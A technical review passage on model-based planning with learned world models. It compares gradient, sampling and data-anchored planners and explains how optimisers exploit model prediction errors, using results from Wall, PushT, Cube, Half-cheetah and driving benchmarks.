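
CEM leads at 40 steps by 12 problems out of 500, which could be chance. At 50 steps, GRASP solves 217 problems, gradient descent 188 and CEM 151. GRASP stays ahead at longer horizons, but at 80 steps it fails on about nine problems in ten. It has no general advantage on shorter plans of 10 to 30 steps. It roughly matches CEM on PointMaze, and on Wall it solves 92% to 95% of problems while CEM solves 98% to 100%.

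Psenka and colleagues tuned every planner separately for each task and horizon and reported results from its best settings. This favours planners with more settings to tune, and GRASP has several that gradient descent lacks. LatCo may also have done poorly partly because Rybkin and colleagues designed it for a different setup, in which the model keeps learning.

In ablations of GRASP at 40 steps, letting gradients flow into the virtual states cut success from 59.0% to 46.6%, or 62 fewer problems solved. This is the best evidence for the routing argument. Success fell to 54.8% without the noise and to 50.6% with twice as much. Without the periodic full-gradient steps, only 1.6% of the plans succeeded, so GRASP depends heavily on the gradients it was designed to avoid. The stop-gradient phase seems to supply good starting points, which ordinary gradient descent then turns into working plans.

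Adding noise to the rollout in ordinary gradient descent, a simpler change, also helped. This method solved up to 55.8% of the problems, and chance could explain the difference from GRASP's 59.0%. A fair test of the virtual states would repeat this comparison at 60 steps, where GRASP's lead over plain gradient descent is largest.

The conference presentation adds results for other models. With LeWM and a horizon of 75 time steps, GRASP scored 70% on Reacher, compared with 42% for gradient descent and 38% for CEM. On PushT it scored 46%, compared with 26% and 22%, but that version was a hybrid planner that used CEM in place of the full-gradient steps. GRASP also came first on Cube and on a Metaworld reaching task, where the strengths of its noise and goal term changed during the search, so the planner varied from task to task. Gradient descent kept up with CEM in several of these tests, whereas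 Nguyen and colleagues found that it did much worse than CEM on LeWM with default settings. The tuning, the horizon or the measure of success could explain the difference.

### Success in the model or in the simulator

According to the February 2026 version of the paper, all its metrics "measure task success under the learned world model". Read literally, this means that a plan counted as successful if the model predicted it would reach the goal region. It could also mean only that the planners used a learned model, with success measured in the simulator. The conference presentation repeats the PushT figures but doesn't specify how success was measured.

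Results from other studies give some support to the literal reading. Agrawal and colleagues found that single plans made with Adam and the original DINO-WM models succeeded in the simulator on 24% of PointMaze problems and 10% of Wall problems. Psenka and colleagues report 91% to 95% for gradient descent on both tasks. They also report at least 98% for CEM on Wall, while Tian and colleagues measured 56% in the simulator even at the search's best iteration. But Psenka and colleagues trained their own models, tuned the planners and used different problems, any of which could have raised their figures.

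If success is judged by the model's predictions, every adversarial plan counts as a success, and planners score higher when they exploit the model's errors more effectively. The PushT table would then rank the planners by how well they search the model, and the ablations would show which parts of GRASP help with that search. Neither could show whether GRASP produces fewer adversarial plans than gradient descent or CEM. CEM's decline at longer horizons would also have to come from harder problems or a weaker search, since prediction errors would not count as failures.

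### How far to trust the action gradients

Psenka and colleagues trust the action gradients because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them exhaustively. The dimension argument supports the first reason. If the model's error has the same slope in every coordinate, a gradient step over 75,264 state coordinates exploits that error about 274 times as effectively as a random step of the same size. For the ten numbers in a PushT action block, a gradient step is only about three times as effective.

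The same argument explains why GRASP works despite the noise it adds. Most directions in such a large space lead away from the encodings of real images, so random noise moves the virtual states off the manifold, and GRASP computes its action gradients at states that were absent from the model's training data. The stop-gradient prevents the optimiser from shifting the states in the most damaging ways. It does not prevent random shifts, but these do much less harm.

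The claim about coverage is weaker, because familiar actions can form a sequence that the model mispredicts, as in the adversarial plans on Cube. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that LeWM often wrongly ranked a nearby action above the recorded one, even from a recorded state. That error is in the gradient that GRASP keeps.

The released Wall model is another example. It predicts only half the movement an action causes, so a planner that relies on it will choose actions that are too large, whether it samples them, backpropagates through a full rollout or uses GRASP's one-step gradients. Tian and colleagues measured an adversarial rate of 68% for MPPI with this model, but they did not test GRASP.

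## The case for keeping plans close to past data

Gradient descent, CEM, MPPI and GRASP all minimise the predicted cost. Several research groups argue that this objective should also account for how familiar a plan is, so they add a term for it and leave the search unchanged. The added term keeps the plan inside the region where the model already predicts well, whereas Agrawal and colleagues retrain the model to predict well over a wider region.

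A short calculation shows what such a term could achieve. Let $u(a)$ measure how unfamiliar a plan is, and suppose that it is never smaller than the model's error, so that $|e(a)| \le u(a)$ for every plan. If the planner minimises $\hat c(a) + u(a)$ and returns $a^*$, then for any other plan $a$

$$c(a^*) \;\le\; \hat c(a^*) + u(a^*) \;\le\; \hat c(a) + u(a) \;\le\; c(a) + 2u(a)$$

A large model error on a single reachable plan could lead the search to a bad plan if there were no penalty. The penalty lets the search find a good plan even when the model is badly wrong almost everywhere, as long as $u$ is small for at least one good plan. If every good plan is unlike the past data, the inequality guarantees very little. Nobody knows the model's error in advance, so the methods below use substitutes for $u$ that may be too small for some plans.

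### A penalty from a denoiser

Boney and colleagues, who described planning as an attack on the agent's own model, proposed a remedy in the same paper. They add the log-probability of the plan under past experience to the predicted return $G$:

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G + \alpha \sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau)$$

Here $x_\tau$ is a short window of the plan, containing predicted observations and planned actions, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. For Half-cheetah, a window holds one state and one action (25 numbers in total). For the chemical reactor, it holds five successive sets of measurements and valve settings (65 numbers in total).

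A gradient planner needs only the slope of $\log p$, and a denoising autoencoder can supply it. Boney and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to recorded windows and train a network $g$ to recover the originals. The network with the smallest squared error outputs the average of all the originals that could have produced a noisy window $\tilde x$, weighted by how likely each one is. The noisy windows have the density

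$$p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx$$

Differentiating this brings down a factor $(x - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$ inside the integral, and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ turns the integral into the average that the network outputs. The result is

$$g(\tilde x) - \tilde x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)$$

The denoiser's correction therefore points towards more familiar windows. Suppose the recorded windows were single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma = 0.5$. The best denoiser then multiplies its input by 0.8. It moves 0.5 to 0.4 and 3 to 2.4, so the less familiar value gets a correction six times as large.

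Let $J_{\tau,i}$ be the Jacobian of the window $x_\tau$ with respect to the action $a_i$. With $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\alpha$, the new term changes the gradient for $a_i$ by

$$\alpha \sum_\tau J_{\tau,i}^\top \big( g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \big)$$

In code, the planner subtracts $\alpha \| g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \|^2$ from the return, where $g(x_\tau)$ is the denoiser's output. Treating that output as a constant during backpropagation reproduces the formula up to a factor of two. Boney and colleagues saw no benefit from treating it as a constant and differentiated through the denoiser as well.

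In the reactor, 10,000 steps of Adam with the penalty produced a plan that reached its targets in about ten hours. The simulated process stayed close to the network's prediction, and production rose much faster than under the conventional controllers.

The Half-cheetah test used PETS, a planning system whose model is an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution over next states. Boney and colleagues trained three such models for 300 episodes each. They then ran each planner for five episodes on each model, replanning after every action.

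| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Adam without the penalty chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, it did about as well as CEM with the penalty. The evidence that the penalty helped CEM is weaker. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 15 episodes, CEM's gain of about 2,000 is a little under two standard errors.

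The penalty also narrowed the gap between predicted and real rewards when the agent executed whole plans without replanning, and it helped Adam more than CEM. In Cartpole, where the planners had found nothing to exploit, it made no noticeable difference.

Boney and colleagues also let agents learn from scratch. Each agent began with random actions, then planned with the penalty and retrained its model and denoiser after every episode. In Half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant task, it found an effective gait within a couple of episodes, sooner than PETS. Part of this speed came from training the model for many more epochs after each episode. With that extra training but no penalty, a single network learned almost as well as PETS, and adding the penalty improved it further.

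However, the agent stopped improving after about ten episodes, and it never matched the performance PETS reached in Half-cheetah after 300 episodes. Boney and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the penalty discourages unfamiliar actions that the agent could learn from.

The quality of the density estimate matters too. One baseline used a Gaussian fitted to the recorded states and actions, with a separate variance for each dimension and no correlations, so it could not represent which actions go with which states. It helped in the first few episodes and then repeatedly led the planner to a poor local optimum. The weight $\alpha$ also needed tuning. With CEM, it ranged from 0.001 in Cartpole to 2 in Half-cheetah, though some of that range may reflect differences in reward scale.

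### Energy

The size of the denoiser's correction can be misleading for planners that compare values, such as CEM. Midway between two equally common clusters of data, their pulls cancel and the correction is zero, so a plan there gets no penalty even though the data contains nothing like it. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) point out more generally that denoising error does not measure probability, and they replace it with a measure that does.

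They write the density of a transition $x = (s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1})$ as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $E$ is called the energy. The constant $Z$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every plan, so the planner can ignore it and maximise

$$\sum_\tau \big[\, r(s_\tau, a_\tau) - \alpha\, E(s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1}) \,\big]$$

The network that outputs $E$ learns from the same denoising task. For a recorded transition $x$ and a noisy copy $y$, training minimises

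$$\big\| x - y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y E(y) \big\|^2$$

so that a step down the energy's slope removes the noise. This requires differentiating the network twice, which makes training slower, but it yields a value for CEM and a gradient for Adam from one network.

On the pretrained Half-cheetah models, CEM with the energy penalty reached 13,052 ± 2,814, only 85 points above CEM with the denoising penalty, which is no real difference given the spreads. When the model had seen only five episodes, the energy penalty kept predicted and real rewards closer together than the denoising penalty did and led to better plans.

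Agents learning from scratch with this penalty performed well in Half-cheetah after 20,000 time steps, or about 17 minutes of experience, and walked reasonably well in Ant after 4,000. In Half-cheetah, PETS and the best model-free methods overtook them later in training. Boney, Kannala and Ilin again suspect that the agents explored too little. They suggest that an agent could use the same network to explore by sometimes seeking out high-energy transitions.

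### Disagreement between predictions

Distance from the data is only a proxy for the model's error. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) instead penalise signs of uncertainty in the model's predictions. Their dataset came from 45 minutes of traffic-camera video of an American motorway and contained 5,596 car trajectories, or about two million transitions. The agent had to learn from this fixed dataset because it could not try out plans in a car.

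Their optimiser adjusts the weights of a driving policy rather than a single plan, but the gradients pass through the same kind of rollout. The policy's cost $C$ rises when the car comes close to other cars or strays over lane markings. To this they add an uncertainty cost:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i \big[\, C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\, U(\hat s_{t+i}) \,\big], \qquad U(\hat s_{t+1}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \text{Var}_k\big( f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t}, a_t)_j \big)$$

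where $\psi$ stands for the policy's weights. The $K$ models $f_{\theta_k}$ are one network with different random sets of hidden units switched off, a technique called dropout. $U$ adds up the variance of their predictions over all $d$ output numbers. The variants should agree near the training data and disagree far from it, and the whole expression is differentiable.

| Policy | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Distance driven (m) | Success (%) |
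|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5 |

Success means reaching the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road. The policy with the lower predicted cost never succeeded. Doing nothing, which keeps the car at constant speed and direction, succeeded 16.2% of the time. The test was somewhat artificial because the other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not react. Henaff and colleagues think this made the task harder.

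The members of an ensemble can agree even far from the data. When their shared prediction is correct, the planner may use the unfamiliar plan, but a disagreement penalty also misses any error they all make. Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble penalty on Wall, using the released predictor and four retrained ones. CEM's success rose from 39% to 61%, and it reached 76% with their own method, which checks the planned actions against the predicted states. If all five predictors learned the faulty position labels, comparing them cannot expose that error.

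### Distance to the data

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, raise a further problem with ensembles. The variance between a few networks fluctuates from place to place and can have local minima far from any data. A gradient planner that tries to reduce it may stop there. They propose the distance to the nearest recorded example, smoothed so that it has useful gradients everywhere:

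$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big( -\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \Big) + C$$

Here the $x_i$ are the recorded state-action pairs and $C$ is a constant that keeps the result positive. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the expression without $C$ approaches half the squared distance to the nearest pair. Up to a constant, $d_\sigma(x)^2$ equals $-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x)$, where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the recordings after adding Gaussian noise. The gradient of $d_\sigma(x)^2$ is $x$ minus a weighted average of the recorded pairs, and an ideal denoiser trained on these pairs would output that average. So the denoising correction of Boney and colleagues is a geometric step towards the data.

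Suh and colleagues prove that if gradient descent minimises this distance while $\sigma$ falls to zero, it ends at a recorded point, except from a set of starting points with probability zero. Distance can also be used to bound the model's error, as the calculation at the start of this section requires. If the size of the error changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, then the error at $x$ is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus $L_e$ times the distance to that point. The constant $L_e$ is usually unknown, but it can be estimated statistically from the data.

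Computing the distance exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset. A network could learn $\log p_\sigma$, but, like a world model, it might have accurate values and inaccurate slopes. Suh and colleagues therefore train a network $s_\theta$ to output the gradient itself, which statisticians call the score. For a recorded pair $x$ and a noisy copy $x'$, it minimises

$$\big\| s_\theta(x', \sigma) + (x' - x)/\sigma^2 \big\|^2$$

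over a decreasing sequence of noise levels. Their method, Score-Guided Planning, then maximises

$$\sum_t \big[\, r_t(x_t, u_t) + \beta \sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x_t, u_t) \,\big]$$

by gradient ascent through the rollout, with $x_t$ now the state and $u_t$ the action. It reduces the noise level during the search, so the penalty is smooth early on and precise later.

The first test was a cart-pole swing-up of 60 steps. Without a penalty, the plan left the region of the training data and failed when executed. With the score penalty, the plan stayed inside that region and the pole swung up. Adam with an ensemble penalty did worse than CEM with the same penalty, which supports the claim about local minima.

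In a second test with far more action dimensions, each action was a 32-by-32-pixel image and a plan had up to 15,360 numbers. CEM made very slow progress. Adam with an ensemble penalty got stuck in plans with unrealistic images, while the score penalty led to plans that worked when executed without replanning.

They also tested the penalty on a robot pushing a real box, with about 100 demonstrations and 750 recorded transitions. The state was the positions of markers on the box, which stay at fixed distances from one another. Without the penalty, the distances between the predicted markers drifted during the rollout, as if the box had changed shape. The penalty pulled the markers back towards their true arrangement, because the recordings contain only rigid boxes.

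The method outscored MOPO, which penalises ensemble uncertainty, on seven of nine datasets in D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets for simulated bodies. Several of these differences are small relative to the spread between runs. The main practical drawback is computation time, since replanning takes one to two seconds per iteration.

### Generating plausible plans and steering them

A planner can also start with plans that resemble past data and then account for reward. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, write that strong optimisers produce plans that look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Their planner, Diffuser, is a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Diffuser applies this process to an array in which each column contains the state and action for one time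 step. It is trained on recorded trajectories and generates new ones that resemble them, without a separate model for predicting the next state.

To obtain useful plans, Janner and colleagues sample from a tilted distribution

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the density of plausible trajectories and $h(\tau)$ is larger for trajectories that suit the task. For rewards, $h$ grows exponentially with the return $J(\tau)$ that a second network predicts. The planner then works as follows:

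1. Fill the array with random noise.
2. Apply one denoising step, which gives a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for a slightly cleaner plan.
3. Shift the mean to $\mu + \alpha \Sigma \nabla J(\mu)$ and draw the cleaner plan from a Gaussian around it.
4. Overwrite the first state with the agent's actual state, and repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.
5. Execute the first action, observe the result and plan again.

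If the task is to reach a goal, the planner can overwrite the last state as well, and the network fills in the path between the first and last states.

The shift in step 3 combines the same two gradients as the penalty methods, one for return and one for familiarity. Suh and colleagues describe Diffuser as solving a variant of their own problem, with a soft penalty instead of exact agreement with a dynamics model. Diffuser resembles collocation in this respect. It also avoids the errors that accumulate in a rollout, because it generates all time steps together. However, its states are still predictions, and executing the actions may lead to different states.

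Increasing the scale $\alpha$ weakens the protection. At zero, the planner only imitates the recordings. Suppose a trajectory were a single number with a standard normal density, and the predicted return rose by 1 for each unit increase in that number. The tilted distribution would then be normal with mean $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, its typical plans are still common in the data. At $\alpha = 5$, a typical plan lies five standard deviations out, at a value that only about one in 3.5 million recorded trajectories would exceed.

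Neither network has learned much about such trajectories. The return network was trained on recorded trajectories with added noise, and if it overestimates the return of some unusual trajectories, strong steering moves plans towards them. The actions in the array may also no longer lead to the states in the array when carried out in the environment. The penalty methods have the same weakness when the penalty's weight is too low.

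### Latent world models

*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) applies these ideas to DINO-WM, one of the image-based models from the earlier sections. It adds a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical data, to detect when a candidate plan takes the world model away from its training distribution. In simulated robot tasks with replanning, the method needed less training data than the alternatives to reach the same performance.

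*CLAW* (2026) uses a hard constraint. Its world model takes latent actions, which are vectors that a separate network infers from recordings. Most vectors that CEM might sample correspond to nothing in those recordings, so the planner replaces each one with its nearest neighbour in the training data before passing it to the model. Like clipping actions to the training range, this constrains individual actions but not their order.

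Planning at two time scales can make the problem worse. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that LeWM's success rate on PushT falls from 94.0% with goals 25 steps away to 18.0% with goals 75 steps away. Adding a second model that plans in larger units, called macro-actions, at first made planning worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CEM exploiting the high-level model's errors, which they remedied by regularising the search towards the data.

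Several planners now take their starting plans from a network trained on the recordings. One example that Liu and colleagues cite is SAGE, which starts CEM from learned subgoals and actions. In *CriticJEPA*, they build a planner around this idea and apply it to H-JEPA, a world model with up to three levels of time scale. At each level, their planner does the following:

1. A network trained on recorded action segments, each labelled with the state it actually reached, proposes a set of plans for the current state and goal.
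2. A few gradient steps refine every proposal by minimising

$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d_a} \big\| a - a_{\text{prop}} \big\|^2$$

3. The world model selects the refined plan with the lowest predicted cost $C$.

Here $d_a$ is the number of values in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term keeps each plan close to the proposal $a_{\text{prop}}$ it came from, so the method needs no separate density estimate. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) describes a similar refinement that uses five Adam steps and a weight of 0.01 on the penalty for moving away from the proposal.

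On AntMaze, the maze task with the four-legged robot, H-JEPA's own gradient planner succeeded in 67.6% of episodes with up to 90 steps per search. Selecting among proposals without any gradient steps gave 78.7%, and five anchored steps gave 89.1% with a 26th of the computation. With one AntMaze model and a fixed number of proposals, success rose from 84.0% without gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. This agrees with the measurement that true cost stops falling after about ten steps of ordinary gradient search. The comparison with H-JEPA's planner changes the starting plans, the number of steps and the anchor at once, so it does not show how much the anchor contributes.

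In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera present a planner for LeWM called LEAP. They give an example from PushT in which CEM pushed the latent cost down to 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's actions. Its plan had moved far from those actions, and its largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's. LEAP minimises

$$E_{\text{total}}(a) = \big\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \big\|^2 + 10\, E_{\text{terminal}}(a)$$

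The second term, $E_{\text{terminal}}$, uses a decoder to translate the last two predicted latent states into numerical descriptions of the scene, and measures their mean squared difference from the description of the goal. A plan must therefore match the goal in two representations. This energy does not measure familiarity, despite its name. Pham and Bera state that neither term guarantees a plan supported by the data. The recordings influence where the search starts, because a network trained on expert action sequences proposes the first plan. Ten iterations of L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature, then refine that plan.

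In 100 trials per task, LEAP averaged 94.8% on PushT, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, compared with 77.5% for CEM. The largest gain was on Cube, from 62% to 100%, and the smallest was on PushT, from 88% to 90%. In an ablation with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the decoder term 91.0% and full LEAP 96.5%. About 14 of the 19.5 points gained over CEM therefore came from the learned starting plans, the optimiser and the final clipping of actions, and the decoder term added the rest. The decoder term uses a numerical description of the goal, which CEM did not have.

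LEAP has no anchor, so a longer search can move far from the starting plan. With 20 iterations instead of 10, its average success rate fell from 96.5% to 91.0%, mostly because Reacher dropped from 92% to 78%. Exploiting the model's errors would explain the drop, but the Reacher difference is small, at seven problems out of 50, and the ablation does not include the gap between predicted and true cost.

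### Better plans that nobody has tried

The main objection to all these methods is that the best plan may be one that nobody has recorded. Take a perfect model of a one-number task with true cost $(a-3)^2$, and recordings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a penalty, the planner finds $a = 3$. Adding $\beta$ times the negative log-density, which is $a^2/2$ plus a constant, moves the answer to

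$$a = \frac{6}{2 + \beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the planner chooses 2, which has a true cost of 1. With $\beta = 4$, it chooses 1, which has a true cost of 4. Since the model makes no errors here, the penalty only makes the plan worse. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Neural networks sometimes extrapolate correctly, and a penalty on distance prevents the planner from benefiting when they do.

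The plateau in Half-cheetah suggests that keeping plans close to past data can substantially limit performance. When Boney and colleagues added random noise to the planned actions to encourage exploration, the agent's later performance improved considerably. They conclude that exploration should be a separate part of the system. A planner without a penalty also explores, but it does so by following the model's mistakes, which could be dangerous in a chemical plant. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings cannot benefit from exploration, because it never sees the results of new actions.

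Plans that stay close to past data can still improve on the behaviour recorded in it. The reactor plan raised production faster than the controllers that had generated all of its training data. On the D4RL dataset of random Half-cheetah movements, Score-Guided Planning scored 31.3, compared with 2.1 for a policy that copied the recorded actions. It outscored the copying policy on seven of the nine datasets, but on recordings of a moderately skilled two-legged walker it scored only 36.2, compared with 75.3 for copying.

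In the driving experiments, Henaff and colleagues also trained policies to follow the recorded trajectories as closely as possible. With a deterministic model, these policies succeeded 63.7% of the time, while policies trained to minimise the driving cost under the uncertainty penalty succeeded 69.1% of the time.

How much a planner is restricted by staying close to past data depends on what has to be familiar. A penalty on single transitions allows any sequence of familiar transitions, including sequences that no recording contains. Diffuser can also produce new sequences, because each of its denoising steps uses only neighbouring time steps. After training on straight paths alone, it generated V-shaped paths by joining two straight pieces. Janner and colleagues see this as a way to reach new plans while keeping each short segment close to the data.

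The same freedom also allows adversarial plans built from familiar actions, like those on Cube. Scoring the predicted states as well may not detect them. Tian and colleagues found that 95% of the adversarial plans on Cube, and all but one on Wall, had predicted final states as close to the training data as real images are. Scoring longer windows would rule out more of these plans, but also more of the useful new ones.

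A plan can resemble past data and still be bad. Liu and colleagues took 300 states in AntMaze and executed eight plans from each of three sources. One source was recorded actions from similar starting states, regardless of the goal at the time. The table gives the correlation between the model's ranking and the true ranking, how much the model underestimated the distance to the goal on average, and the true distance for the plan the model ranked first.

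| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Underestimate | True distance of chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposals for the goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but choosing among them gave the worst outcome because few of them led towards the goal. After gradient search, its ranking was no better than chance, but the chosen plans were almost as good as the chosen proposals, so the search had made progress before it began to exploit the model. In a related test on 720 states, choosing among 100 proposals instead of eight reduced the true distance to 20.2, lower than gradient search reached with any number of steps.

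Current benchmarks barely test how much novelty these methods give up. In the LEAP tests, the start and the goal are 25 steps apart in the same recorded trajectory, so a plan close to the data always exists. On Cube, a single proposal from Liu and colleagues' network solved every problem without search. AntMaze is a somewhat harder test because Liu and colleagues generated 50 new start-goal pairs after they had finished developing the method. Their planner solved 92.0% of these, and H-JEPA's gradient planner solved 74.7%. However, the maze was the same, and the new routes could still consist of recorded movements.

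## Whether sampling planners avoid adversarial plans

Sampling over a wide region reduces the effect of narrow errors in the predicted cost. But CEM and MPPI still favour the action sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and these are more likely to be ones whose cost the model underestimates. How often this ruins a plan depends heavily on the task and the model. In tests by Tian and colleagues, CEM kept every problem it had solved on PointMaze, while MPPI lost about two-thirds of those it had solved on Wall.

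### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the winning one will tend to be too high, because an overestimate makes an option more likely to win. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

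A planner selects the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, so it favours candidates whose cost the model underestimates. If $N$ equally good candidates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest predicted cost is below the true cost by an amount that grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. This gap averages about $2.9\sigma$ for the 300 candidates of one CEM iteration and $3.8\sigma$ for 9,000, so thirty times as many candidates increase it by only about a third.

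Repeated selection increases the effect of model error. In the earlier example of a plan with 1,000 numbers, a random step typically changed the model's error by 0.063, and a gradient step of the same size changed it by 2.0. If the true cost is flat, the best of 300 random steps lowers the predicted cost by about 0.18 through error alone. CEM averages its 30 elites, which lowers it by about 0.11 per iteration, and starts the next iteration from that average. In a plan this long, selection along a single direction hardly narrows the distribution in any one coordinate, so the gains accumulate. After about 18 iterations, they add up to 2.0, the same as the gradient step. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* describes the general pattern, in which an optimiser keeps evaluating action sequences with favourable errors, even if such errors are rare in the training data.

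Errors that all candidates share do no harm, because they leave the ranking unchanged. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, executed candidates from CEM's last iteration and found that 35% to 83% of the variance in the cost error was a constant shared by all candidates from the same state. What matters is how large the remaining errors are compared with the true differences. If the candidates' true costs have standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors are independent of them, the share of a predicted difference that is real averages

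$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Tian and colleagues measured shares of 85% and 44% on Wall at iterations 10 and 20, which therefore imply errors 0.42 and 1.13 times as large as the true differences. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm, in a correction to their paper, that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart. CEM instead brings the values closer together, because it narrows its search to candidates that are nearly tied.

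Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, this shrinks every estimate towards a common average by the same factor. A planner would then assign its plan a lower value but would still choose the same one. The choice can change only if the adjustment discounts some candidates more than others, as a penalty on unfamiliar plans does.

Averaging several models is another option, since errors that differ between models partly cancel. Lu and colleagues further trained three copies of LeWM on PushT and ranked candidates by their average standardised cost plus a penalty for disagreement. With replanning, the success rate was 92.0%, compared with 89.6% for a single copy. A single copy with three times as many samples reached 89.3%, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. The method cannot remove errors common to all the copies, and copies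 trained by the same recipe shared at least 72% of their error on the best candidates.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues executed the mean of CEM's distribution after each of its 30 iterations, on 148 problems for Wall and 200 each for Cube and TwoRoom.

On Wall with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. The median predicted cost fell throughout, but the median true cost rose after iteration 11. With LeWM, the success rate fell from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, the search reduced the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

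They then measured the adversarial rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The table gives each rate, with the number of problems lost out of those solved at some iteration in brackets. A dash means they did not measure the rate for MPPI.

| Task | World model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
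| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The rate depends on both the model and the task. With DINO-WM, CEM loses half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze. With JEPA-WM, it loses far fewer on Wall. MPPI does worse than CEM on Wall with both models and about equally well on Cube and TwoRoom. A low temperature could explain MPPI's results on Wall, because its weighted average would then depend mostly on the few best-scoring samples.

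The final success rate can hide many of these losses, because the search also solves some problems late. On Cube, CEM's success fell by only four percentage points from its peak, although the final plans failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved. The adversarial rate has the opposite bias because it counts every loss, including those of plans that hover around the edge of the success region, so a rate of a few per cent may mean little. A rate of zero is also uncertain with so few problems, since a planner with a true rate of 6% would lose none of 50 problems about one time in twenty.

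Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with an earlier, working one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time, as expected from a search that keeps lowering the predicted cost. The planner therefore could not have picked the working plan by comparing predicted costs.

The rise in true cost on Wall remains unexplained. If 44% of a predicted difference is real, choosing plans with lower predicted costs should still lower the true cost a little. The 44% is an average, so the ranking may have reversed on the problems that CEM lost. Averaging the elites could also have produced a bad plan from good ones, for instance if some pass through the door earlier than others, but this is less likely late in the search, when the samples lie close together.

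### Larger budgets and clipped actions

If CEM failed because it searched too little, a larger budget should help. Tian and colleagues tried three times as many samples and twice as many iterations. They also tried clipping every sampled action to the range of the training data. The table gives the success rates of single plans in percent.

| CEM setting | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
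| 300 samples, 30 iterations | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| 900 samples, 30 iterations | 45 | 59 | 76 |
| 300 samples, 60 iterations | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Stopped at its best iteration | 56 | 68 | 80 |
| Actions clipped to the training range | 52 | 61 | 70 |

Neither larger budget brought a significant gain, and doubling the iterations lowered success on Wall to 28%. Stopping early worked better on Wall. With the stopping point chosen on a separate set of problems, success was 56% on Wall, 68% on Cube and 77% on TwoRoom. Choosing the stopping point requires executing plans, because the predicted cost can't be used to tell when the search has gone on too long. The protocol released with DINO-WM happens to stop each Wall search after ten iterations, just before success starts to decline.

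On Wall, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On TwoRoom, it cut the rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered the success rate. Clipping did not change the adversarial rate on Cube, where the bad plans combine familiar actions.

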